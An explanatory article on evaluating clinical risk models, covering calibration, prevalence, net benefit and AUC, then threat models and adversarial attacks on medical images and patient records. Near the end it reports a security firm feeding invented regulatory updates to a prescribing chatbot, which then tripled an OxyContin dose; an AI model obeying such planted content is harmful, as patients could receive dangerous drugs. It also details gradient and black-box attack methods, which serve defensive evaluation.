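The threshold rule works only if predicted risks match true risks. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, so some with predictions below 10% had true risks above it. Van Calster and colleagues, still counting a miss as nine false alarms, found that total harm was lowest at a cutoff of 6%, where it was 0.35 per woman, compared with 0.38 at 10%. If a model's predicted risks are wrong by enough, following it can do more harm than treating everyone or no one.

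Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the condition.
- Weak calibration: the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average.
- Moderate calibration: among patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20%, 20% have the condition, and the same holds at every other risk.
- Strong calibration: the predictions are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which is practically impossible to achieve.

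They recommend checking the moderate level with a plot of predicted against observed risk, because a single summary number can hide that a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones. A developer can often correct calibration at the first two levels by fitting a simple equation that shifts and stretches the predictions, but this requires outcome data from the new patients.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model used for a single decision needs only to put patients on the correct side of the threshold. If it predicts 60% for people whose true risk is 80%, a doctor who treats patients at 10% risk or higher will still treat them.

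Good calibration can also be misleading once doctors use a model. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients may die, and their deaths will then appear to confirm the predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models can harm patients through such self-fulfilling prophecies and still have good calibration or discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk). Evaluators therefore also need to study how a model changes treatment and outcomes.

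### When the disease is rarer than in the test data

Suppose a clinic uses models A and B where only 2% of patients have the disease, and each model keeps its sensitivity and specificity. Among 1,000 patients, A now misses two and raises 196 false alarms, for a weighted harm of 214. B misses six and raises 49, for a weighted harm of 103. Treating no one gives a weighted harm of 180, so A, previously the better model, is now worse than using no model. A does less harm than B only when prevalence is above about 7.7%.

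If the clinic knows its own prevalence, it can correct the predicted risks. Elkan's formula amounts to multiplying each patient's odds of disease by the new odds of disease in the population and dividing by the old. A change in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies the odds by (1/49) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.18. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has a corrected risk of 2%, and only patients with an original prediction of about 38% or more still reach the 10% threshold for action.

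The correction assumes that the model's scores have the same distribution among sick patients in both places, and likewise among healthy patients. That is plausible if two hospitals differ only in the share of their patients who are sick. It is less plausible if a model built on hospital patients is used in a screening programme, where tumours tend to be smaller and at an earlier stage. Sensitivity will then probably change too, and the evaluator needs new data.

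### Weighting for rarity and weighting for harm

When a disease is rare, many developers discard healthy patients from the training data, duplicate sick ones or create artificial sick ones until the two groups are the same size. Others leave the data alone and give more weight to errors on sick patients during training. Developers can use the same techniques to account for the harm of missing a sick patient, so it is easy to confuse that purpose with correcting for rarity.

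Elkan worked out how to reweight training data to reflect harm. To make a model that normally acts at 50% act at 10% instead, the developer multiplies the number (or the weight) of healthy patients by 1/9. This factor is the same at any prevalence, whereas balancing the groups uses a factor set by prevalence alone. With 10 sick patients and 990 healthy ones, balancing multiplies the healthy group by 1/99 and so treats a miss as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, whatever doctors or patients think. A developer who then added a harm weight of nine would be treating a miss as 891 times as harmful (99 × 9).

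Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Analytics for Care and Management of Patients With Acute Diseases*, show how a weight meant to correct class imbalance can be confused with one meant to reflect harm. They predicted two liver-related complications in 6,545 patients with peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Only 41 patients developed one complication and 174 the other. To deal with the imbalance, the researchers resampled the data and set an initial misclassification "cost" of 200, taken from related research. Read as a harm weight, 200 would imply treating anyone with a risk above 0.5%. The researchers set the same initial cost for both complications, although they described one as more severe, and they judged the results by measures such as AUC, which contain no harm weights.

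Balancing can also damage a model. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They built models on the original training data and on three balanced versions, then tested them on 674 women. All had an AUC of about 0.79 or 0.80. With a cutoff of 50%, the models from the original data had a sensitivity of about 30%, while those from balanced data reached 69% to 75%. Lowering the original models' cutoff to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar results to balancing.

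The balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. At thresholds of 30% or more, their net benefit was negative, so treating no one would have been better. In simulations covering 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and disease frequency, balancing did not systematically improve AUC either. These experiments used logistic regression, so they don't rule out a benefit for neural networks. For most risk models, though, it is simpler and safer to follow Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are, then apply the harm weights to the predicted probabilities.

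### Averaging over a range of prevalence

An evaluator often knows only roughly how common a disease will be where doctors use the model. Flores and colleagues propose fixing the harm weight, asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and averaging the net benefit over that range. They space the prevalences evenly on a log-odds scale, so the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about as much as the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Their method corrects the predicted risks for each prevalence before applying the threshold.

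The choice of prevalence range can determine which model scores better. If models A and B keep their original classifications, their average weighted harms per 1,000 patients between 2% and 20% prevalence are 257 and 265, so A is slightly better. Lowering the bottom of the range to 1% changes the averages to 246 and 226, so B is better. An evaluator should therefore report the weighted harm at both ends of the range along with the average.

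Flores and colleagues developed the method because they think the usual measures fail in the clinic. Accuracy weights both errors equally, depends on the prevalence in the test data, and doesn't account for how high each predicted risk is. AUC describes how well the model would do if its risks were perfectly calibrated. They also show that AUC is equivalent to an average of accuracy over many prevalences, with weights that depend on the model's own scores and so can differ between two models.

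Their example uses predictions of death from a public American intensive care dataset. The model's AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, meaning it better separated those who died from those who survived. However, its predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The researchers caution that the dataset included too few African American patients to generalise from.

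The method needs trustworthy bounds on prevalence, and its formulas become unwieldy if the harm weight is uncertain too. It also assumes that disease produces the features the model uses, which suits diagnosis better than predicting future illness.

### The case for AUC

David Hand, a statistician, made a similar objection to AUC in 2009, arguing that it measures different models by different standards. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives the example of a lender who, at the same 90% threshold, might accept six in ten loan applicants using one model but only four in ten using another. A 2011 reply argued that AUC has a consistent meaning if the cutoff is the score of a randomly chosen person. That is mathematically sound, but doctors don't choose cutoffs at random.

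The better defence of AUC is that it is meant only to measure how well a model ranks patients, and recalibration can't fix poor ranking. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC), because it wasn't designed to account for the harm errors cause. Developers may also have to choose among many candidate models before anyone has settled the threshold. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), which concerns education, points out that they need a single number to sort the candidates by, and that a score for one threshold may be a poor choice if people will use the predictions as general advice.

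AUC can also expose a false improvement. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), researchers gave language models examples of similar patients when predicting which people with cancer would die. Accuracy rose, but the researchers used AUC as their main measure and also tested whether moving the cutoff could produce the same gain. They concluded that the examples had made the models predict fewer deaths without making them better at telling who would die.

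*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves only a loose link between AUC and net benefit. Over a fixed set of thresholds, a higher AUC raises the upper bound on a model's net benefit but not the lower bound. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* describes a comparison of three models for predicting brain infections in intensive care. No model was clearly best on discrimination and calibration, but only one had a positive net benefit over a wide range of thresholds. It makes sense to narrow down the candidates by AUC and then choose among them by net benefit.

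### When the cost depends on time

A fixed weight for each miss doesn't suit sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the timing of treatment matters. In septic shock, its most severe form, one study linked each hour of delay in treatment to a 3.6% to 9.9% increase in mortality. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, an international competition that scored models by when they predicted sepsis. Every hour, each model used a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details to give a positive or negative prediction.

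| Patient | Model's prediction that hour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Develops sepsis | Sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | Small penalty |
| Develops sepsis | Sepsis, from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | Reward, highest at 6 hours before |
| Develops sepsis | No sepsis, from 6 hours before onset | Penalty that grows with time |
| Never develops sepsis | Sepsis | Small penalty |
| Never develops sepsis | No sepsis | Zero |

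The organisers added up the hourly scores and rescaled the total:

utility = (U_model − U_none) / (U_best − U_none).

U_none is the total for a model that never predicts sepsis. Such a model scores 0, like "treat none" on a decision curve. U_best is the highest possible total, and a model that reaches it scores 1. A model scores below 0 if its false alarms outweigh its useful warnings.

Teams trained their models on 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, and the organisers tested them on 24,819 others, including some from a third system that the teams had never seen. In the first two systems, models with a higher AUC usually had a higher utility (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the third, the correlation was only 0.05. Models with a higher AUC in the first two systems usually had a higher AUC in the third as well, but utility in the first two barely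 predicted utility in the third. Most likely, the models still ranked patients fairly well but used cutoffs that did not suit the third system, a problem that an evaluator looking only at AUC would have missed.

Like net benefit, the sepsis score can mislead if its weights are poorly chosen. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to reflect "broad clinical realities" and suggest that each hospital adapt them to its own preferences. Hourly scoring adds another assumption, because it penalizes a ten-hour false alarm ten times as much as a one-hour false alarm, even if a nurse checks the patient only once. A hospital that counted each episode once could rank the same models differently.

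## Deciding who could alter the inputs, and within what limits

Before testing a model against tampered inputs, an evaluator needs to decide who could alter them and by how much. The test is pointless without limits, because an attacker who could replace a sick patient's whole record with a healthy person's would defeat any model.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's aim, access, knowledge and limits. For a clinical system, it should cover five things:

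- **Aim:** the wrong output the attacker wants. Someone who wants insurers to pay for unneeded operations will cause false positives, and someone who wants a doctor to miss a cancer will cause a false negative, so the aim largely decides which harm weight applies.
- **Point of access:** the place between the patient and the model where the attacker can change data.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs or less, but can still learn by submitting many inputs or by practising on a similar model.
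- **Reach:** the number of records the attacker can alter.
- **Exposure:** the check, document or person that would reveal the change.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of research on healthcare AI security, that doctors and nurses can query a model and control the data it receives but usually have only black-box access. Researchers often assume a stronger attacker. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) mainly simulated white-box attacks and acknowledges that real attackers often face more constraints. A white-box test is still useful as a worst case because details of a model can leak, but an evaluator should also run a test that matches what the most likely attacker knows.

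### Why medicine might attract attackers

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that American healthcare gives many people a reason to manipulate models. Insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning. They want to minimize payments, while doctors and hospitals want to maximize them. Medical fraud is already a $250 billion industry, and many clinics "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. As insurers begin to ask for images and notes to support claims, people who now choose billing codes to increase their payments will have a reason to alter the images and notes too.

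In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) describe medicine's weak points in more detail. Specialists often disagree about a diagnosis, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases is unlikely to arouse suspicion. Developers build most medical image models from the same few public networks, so an attack prepared on one model may work on another. Hospitals have no shared way to check that data are authentic, and they are slow to replace software. In 2013 most of them still used a set of disease codes published in 1978, although a new edition had come out in 1990.

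Clinics also take medical images from standard positions, so an alteration doesn't have to work from many angles, as one meant to fool a self-driving car would. But the researchers acknowledge that this uniformity could make defences easier to design.

All this shows motive and opportunity, but it doesn't show that attacks are a leading danger. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), lead author Finlayson writes that attacks are "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He worries more about problems such as models that fail in new groups of patients. He also thought attacks on imaging models were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used such models for approvals.

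### Four attackers

The table applies the five headings to four possible attackers.

| | Billing fraudster | Patient seeking a prescription | Trial sponsor | Outsider who wants to hurt someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Payment for unneeded procedures | A drug that a doctor would refuse | Better scores after treatment | A missed diagnosis or wrong treatment |
| Point of access | Images and codes the clinic submits | Answers the patient gives | Images the sponsor holds before review | A break-in to a hospital's systems |
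| Knowledge | Past approvals and refusals | Practice on a public version | Possibly a copy of the model | Usually little |
| Reach | Thousands of the clinic's own records | One record | Every image in a trial | One record or a whole hospital's |
| Exposure | Original images, audits | Pharmacy and medical records, a doctor's review | Originals kept elsewhere, independent readers | Security logs, symptoms that don't fit |

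The fraudster in the 2018 paper is a dermatologist who removes harmless moles for money. A real dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model to confirm each case, such a doctor could submit photographs of other patients' cancers. But skin images are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could catch him by comparing each photograph with earlier ones of the same patient. A slightly altered photograph of the right patient would pass that check, but it would fail a comparison with a copy stored when the picture was taken. This fraud costs the insurer money, but it also subjects the patient to a needless operation, so it belongs in a score of clinical harm.

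In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and a patient could try to deceive it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy dispensing record, unlike a full medical record, does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure trends or new diagnoses. A patient who wanted to stay on a drug could therefore hide a condition that makes it unsafe. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their medical record or speak to a clinician, but it would let them decline, and a patient hiding a condition probably would. The pilot's other limits are harder to evade. It covers about 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances such as opioids, and in its first phase requires a physician to review every renewal.

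In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues imagined a trial sponsor altering patients' post-treatment images so that a regulator's algorithm would find an improvement. The American drug regulator, the FDA (2025), has since qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which scores liver biopsies from people with a fatty liver disease called MASH. The European regulator, the EMA, has qualified the same tool. Pathologists look at the whole slide and accept or reject each score, so an attacker would also need them to accept the false scores. Blinding is another obstacle, because if nobody at the company knows which patients took the drug, altering every image would improve the placebo group's scores too. A successful fraud could still harm far more people than those whose records were altered, because future patients would take a drug that does not work.

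The outsider is probably the least likely of the four to alter the inputs. Finlayson dismissed the idea of a malicious doctor changing cancer diagnoses, telling Axios that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). In his FAQ, he compares such attacks to pacemaker hacking, which had been possible for more than a decade though few people seemed motivated to try it. Criminals who break into hospitals can also make money more directly with ransomware. But an outsider who wanted to cause harm would choose the worst error available and might reach thousands of patients. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, so an evaluator should report its possible harm separately instead of averaging it with the harm from more likely attacks.

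### Attack or workaround?

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many supposed attacks look just like workarounds, in which staff adjust an input because the system would otherwise get the case wrong. In the earlier notation, an attack turns a correct output, f(x) = y, into a wrong one, f(x + δ) ≠ y, while a workaround turns a wrong output, f(x) ≠ y, into a correct one, f(x + δ) = y. Telling them apart requires knowing the right answer y, which is often uncertain in medicine.

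In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, an insurer's model rejects a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, for a patient whose doctor is certain she needs it. The doctor adds phrases or billing codes that will get the prescription approved. This is a workaround if the doctor is right about the patient, but it may feed an addiction if the doctor is wrong. Slee describes welfare caseworkers in Ontario who similarly learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system would produce the decisions the caseworkers thought the law required.

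The dispute affects which defences are worth having. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can tell whether anyone changed it later. Slee replies that this would also prevent workarounds and turn doctors into supervised data-entry technicians. He also thinks treating doctors as the most likely attackers means taking the insurer's side.

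His case against hashes seems overstated. A hash reveals a change without preventing it, and a hospital could allow corrections if staff recorded the reason. Hashing images also wouldn't restrict the words and codes a doctor chooses, as in the oxycodone example. But if doctors had to defend every correction to an insurer, busy ones would probably make fewer, and some patients would go without care they needed. The complaint about taking sides is fair when applied to the 2019 paper, which has little about attacks by insurers. The 2018 paper does include such an attack, in which an insurer alters mildly abnormal eye scans to avoid paying for surgery.

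An evaluator can take account of Slee's objection by judging each change to the inputs by its effect on the patient. When testing a defence, they should count the useful corrections it blocks as well as the attacks it stops.

### Evidence of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sophisticated attacks had not yet appeared in healthcare, although cruder manipulation of billing was very common. Since then, no well-documented case has emerged of someone subtly altering a deployed clinical model's inputs to harm a patient. Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe tests by researchers.

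Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard fed invented regulatory updates to Doctronic's public chatbot, which then tripled the usual dose of OxyContin (oxycodone). Mindgard did not test the version that Utah uses, and Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled drugs whatever appears in a conversation. HiddenLayer (2026), another security firm, took under two hours to find a serious weakness in an AI assistant that was writing up medical visits for more than two million patients a week. Both findings show that deployed systems have had weaknesses, but neither is evidence that anyone exploited them against patients.

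Demonstrations are easy to mistake for attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public register, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), which describes an experiment. In an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), a researcher had to explain that an attack on medical note-taking software, described in a paper on corrupted training data, was "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

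Real attacks on hospitals are usually less subtle than tampering with a model's inputs. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that a single phishing email forced a county's health service to work on paper for months. That attack disabled computers but did not change a model's predictions. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker altering chest X-rays at a British hospital trust, but it names neither the trust nor the software. There is no known confirmation from the health service, a regulator or the press, so the story should not count as evidence.

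The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen. People can't see a well-made alteration, and a hospital that keeps no hash or untouched copy has nothing to compare it with. But models have spread widely since 2019, and frequent attacks would probably have left some trace.

### Limits on changes to a patient record

A perturbation budget, such as a maximum change of ε to each pixel, works for images because all pixels use the same scale and a small change to any of them leaves the picture looking the same. The fields of a patient record have different units and meanings. A change of 1 is trivial for blood pressure in mmHg but can turn "no diabetes" into "diabetes". Dividing each change by the field's usual spread puts the changes on a common scale but still allows some that make no sense.

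Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data. They group the rules for a valid record into three kinds. Some fields, such as date of birth, cannot change. Others must stay within a range or a fixed list of values. Some fields also depend on each other, so changing one requires changing another. The evaluator can replace ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with the requirement that the altered record x′ belong to F(x), the set of records that obey these rules and that the attacker could submit for that patient.

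Here are two alterations to the record of an invented 62-year-old woman.

| Field | True record | Impossible record | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Diabetes (0 = no, 1 = yes) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimated kidney filtration rate, mL/min/1.73 m² | 83 | 78 | 83 |
| C-reactive protein, mg/L | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 146 | 146 | 138 |

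Every change in the impossible record is small, but each breaks a rule. Her age no longer matches her date of birth, and a diabetes code is either present or absent, so it can't be recorded as a tenth. Laboratories calculate the filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, so it can't fall by five while creatinine stays the same. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is a concentration and can't be negative. The possible record has one larger change, a drop of eight points in blood pressure, which is within the ordinary variation between readings. If she measures her blood pressure at home, she could report the lower figure. The impossible record might still be closer to the true record than the possible one is, if a simple distance is used to compare them.

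Some inputs are related, but not by an exact formula. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. A sharp drop in only one is possible, but a doctor would suspect a laboratory error.

A record can also be misleading when every entry in it is true. Finlayson and colleagues found that the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended instead listing the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. No range check would catch this substitution, and Slee would probably call it a workaround.

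The rules also depend on the attacker. A patient can misreport her smoking but can't edit a hospital's laboratory results. An intruder in the hospital's database might change even her age, although someone could detect the change by comparing the record with another document. The evaluator should therefore write a separate list of changeable fields for each threat model.

A tampered record can be valid and still be an unfair test of the model. If an attacker replaces a normal creatinine result with one that indicates kidney failure, a good model should respond to it, as a good doctor would. This may harm the patient, but the remedy is to protect the laboratory data, since a model that ignored the result would endanger patients whose kidneys really were failing. To test the model itself, the evaluator should use changes that would not alter a careful doctor's decision.

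### What researchers have tested

Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles on the security and privacy of healthcare AI from ten years of computer security and AI publications. They report that 43.8% of studies concerned evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, and 8.2% concerned attacks that make a model unavailable or useless. By medical use, 41.1% were about diagnosis from images and only about 2% about predicting a person's risk of disease.

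The survey found two evasion studies on risk prediction. One replaced codes in electronic health records, and the other attacked a model that estimates susceptibility to cancer from genetic and other molecular data. It found no work on poisoning the training data of such models or making the models unavailable. The 2% slightly understates the research on patient records, because the survey puts diagnosis from health records in a different category. Still, most of what researchers know about attacks on medical models comes from images, where the rules about valid records hardly apply. Medical journals may not close this gap soon, since two widely used reporting guidelines for medical AI, TRIPOD and CONSORT-AI, do not require security analysis.

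Neither study examined a short equation such as PREVENT, which estimates cardiovascular risk. Its formula is public, so every attacker has white-box knowledge, and a patient who wanted to obtain or avoid a statin could work out which answers to change. An evaluator could just as easily calculate how many patients a believable change in blood pressure or smoking status would move across a treatment threshold.

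## Running the attacks on images and patient records

An attack is a search for the change to a model's input, within the attacker's limits, that most damages its output. Stronger attacks search more thoroughly, but no such search can prove that a model is safe, because it may miss a harmful change. The accuracy an evaluator measures under attack is therefore an upper limit, since a stronger attack could reduce it further.

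### A single step along the gradient

The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced in 2014. It changes every input by the full budget ε, each in the direction that makes the prediction worse:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L).

L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct answer. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each input rises, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each rate.

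For example, a logistic model might have three inputs, measured in standard deviations, with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. It gives a patient who has the disease log-odds of −2.00, which is a risk of 11.9%. Her doctor acts on risks of 10% or more, so the model correctly flags her. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 wants the model to miss her.

| Input | Weight | Change | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
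| First | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| Second | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.10 |
| Third | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | −0.32 |

Her log-odds fall to −2.32 and her risk to 8.9%, below the threshold. No other change within the same budget could lower her risk further, because a logistic model's weights are the same for every patient. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the best direction at the start of the step may be a poor one by the end.

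### Repeated steps and smallest changes

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α × sign(∇L)].

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any input that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The search often starts from a random point within the budget. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, used 20 steps of one tenth of ε each, which is enough to cross from one side of the budget to the other.

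Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, published in 2017, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ).

The first term is the size of the change. The second is large while the model still favours the correct answer, and it shrinks as a wrong answer overtakes it. The constant c sets the balance between them. The result shows how close each patient is to a wrong answer, which an evaluator can compare with ordinary measurement error. For the patient above, moving all three inputs by 0.123 would have reached the threshold, so the attacker's budget of 0.2 was larger than necessary.

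AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and the Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

### When the attacker sees only outputs

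An attacker who can't inspect the model has three main options. One is to train a substitute model, alter inputs until they fool it, and submit those inputs to the real model. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, cites an early experiment in which more than 84% of inputs made this way fooled the target model, although the attackers had seen only its predicted labels.

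If the model reports a risk, the attacker can instead estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time and recording how the risk changes. With four queries, the attacker could recover all three weights of the logistic model above. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 inputs, so attackers need methods that use fewer queries for images.

If the model gives only a yes or no, the attacker can start from a case that already gets the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the patient's real data, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. This is called a boundary attack. It usually takes many queries, but it works on models that have no gradient, such as those built from decision trees.

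### Results on medical images

In their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues attacked models for three specialties, all using the ResNet-50 network design. The PGD attacks ran for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, and the changes were invisible to people. For the transferred attacks, the researchers created the altered images using a separately trained copy of the network.

| Accuracy | Eye photographs (diabetic eye disease) | Chest X-rays (collapsed lung) | Skin photographs (melanoma) |
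|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, full knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Random guessing would have been right about half the time on balanced data, so 0% accuracy means the attack reversed the model's answers. The patches were visible patterns that worked on any image, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that a doctor could attach one to a camera lens. They proposed storing a hash of each picture when it is taken, but the hash would not reveal this tampering, because the picture would already include the patch when it was hashed.

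These results are historical and came from models the researchers had built themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues later trained five networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, ten times each, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. Networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy performed very differently under attack. Three of the five networks are shown here.

| Network | Untouched | FGSM | PGD |
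|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 24.6% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical teams without security expertise choose the smallest model that performs adequately. One possible reason is that, in their maps of which pixels mattered, the small network relied mostly on the relevant part of the image, while ResNet-50 also used areas unrelated to the disease.

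The advice is plausible, but the table shows the budget at which the networks differed most. On retinal scans, the widest gap under PGD was smaller, at 78% against 36%. The budget's units are also unclear. The images were scaled from 0 to 1 but the budgets went up to 10, so a budget of 1 probably means one of the 256 brightness levels, a tiny change. The pattern did not always hold after the researchers trained the networks on attacked images. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 then became the most robust. They ran no output-only attack, so a team that follows the advice should add one.

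In a more recent audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet121 network to tell COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs apart on chest X-rays. A single-step attack with a budget of 0.021, about 2% of the brightness range, cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. This result is less informative than it appears because the samples were small. The test used 150 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 62.0% figure runs from 54% to 70%. The network was trained on only 600 of the dataset's 85,318 images, probably far fewer than a commercial product would use.

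The attack was weak too. When the researchers doubled the budget to 0.043, accuracy rose to 64.0%. An attacker with a larger budget can still make any of the smaller changes, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot rise as the budget grows. A single-step attack can miss those smaller changes because it always moves the full distance. Even at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 34.7%, about what random guessing among three classes would give. Finlayson and colleagues reached 0% with a small budget and 20 steps. A stronger attack on DenseNet121 would probably have brought accuracy well below 62%.

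Attackers can change an image without editing its pixels directly. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to rebuild each X-ray from a compressed copy with added noise. A short text prompt guided the generator, and the attack adjusted only the numbers that represented the prompt until the classifier made a mistake. For a DenseNet model that detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack each lowered it to 0.45 and left more visible traces.

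A clinician then compared the original and rebuilt images. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in a test covering many diseases. In the remaining quarter of that second test, the rebuilt X-ray may have shown something different, and a model that changed its answer may have been right. A limit on pixel distance would not have revealed this, so evaluators who use image generators need doctors to check the results, preferably more than one.

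### Results on patient records

An attack on a patient record has to keep the record valid, for example by leaving the date of birth unchanged. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested models on survival data from intensive-care patients, with 186 fields and 31 rules linking them. Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which developers train on large numbers of artificial tables. A hospital can then supply its own past patients' records as examples and get predictions without further training.

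The attack had two stages. The first was a version of PGD that penalized broken rules and repaired the record after each step. The second was a genetic search, which needs only the model's outputs. It generates many altered records and keeps recombining the best ones. The table gives each model's sensitivity. The positive cases were presumably the patients who died, since death was the rarer outcome.

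| Model | Untouched | Gradient attack | Gradient attack and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 77.6% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 80.4% | Not applicable | 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 79.7% | 7.9% | 5.5% |

STG was by far the most robust of the five models, but a hospital choosing by ordinary sensitivity would pick XGBoost or TabNet over it. The search hardly lowered STG's sensitivity further, which suggests that the first result was not an artifact of the gradient attack. The foundation models, though newer, were about as fragile as XGBoost.

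Attackers could do damage without access to the target model. Records altered to fool TabNet cut the sensitivity of a random forest from 49.3% to 11.9%, close to the 11.0% reached by attacking the forest directly. On this dataset, an attacker with only a tenth of the patient examples supplied to a foundation model could also do almost as much damage as one with all of them.

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested models that predict death in intensive care from six vital signs, age and sex. Because tree models have no usable gradient, Eniolade calculated the direction of attack from a substitute logistic model. With changes to the inputs limited to 0.05 standard deviations, AUC fell by 0.23 for a logistic model and by 0.68 for a random forest, but did not fall for an XGBoost model trained on attacked records.

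AI agents carried out these tests from written instructions, without ready-made code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. Running an attack is now cheap, even for a hospital with no security team. But the agents followed a set procedure and would have reproduced any flaw in it.

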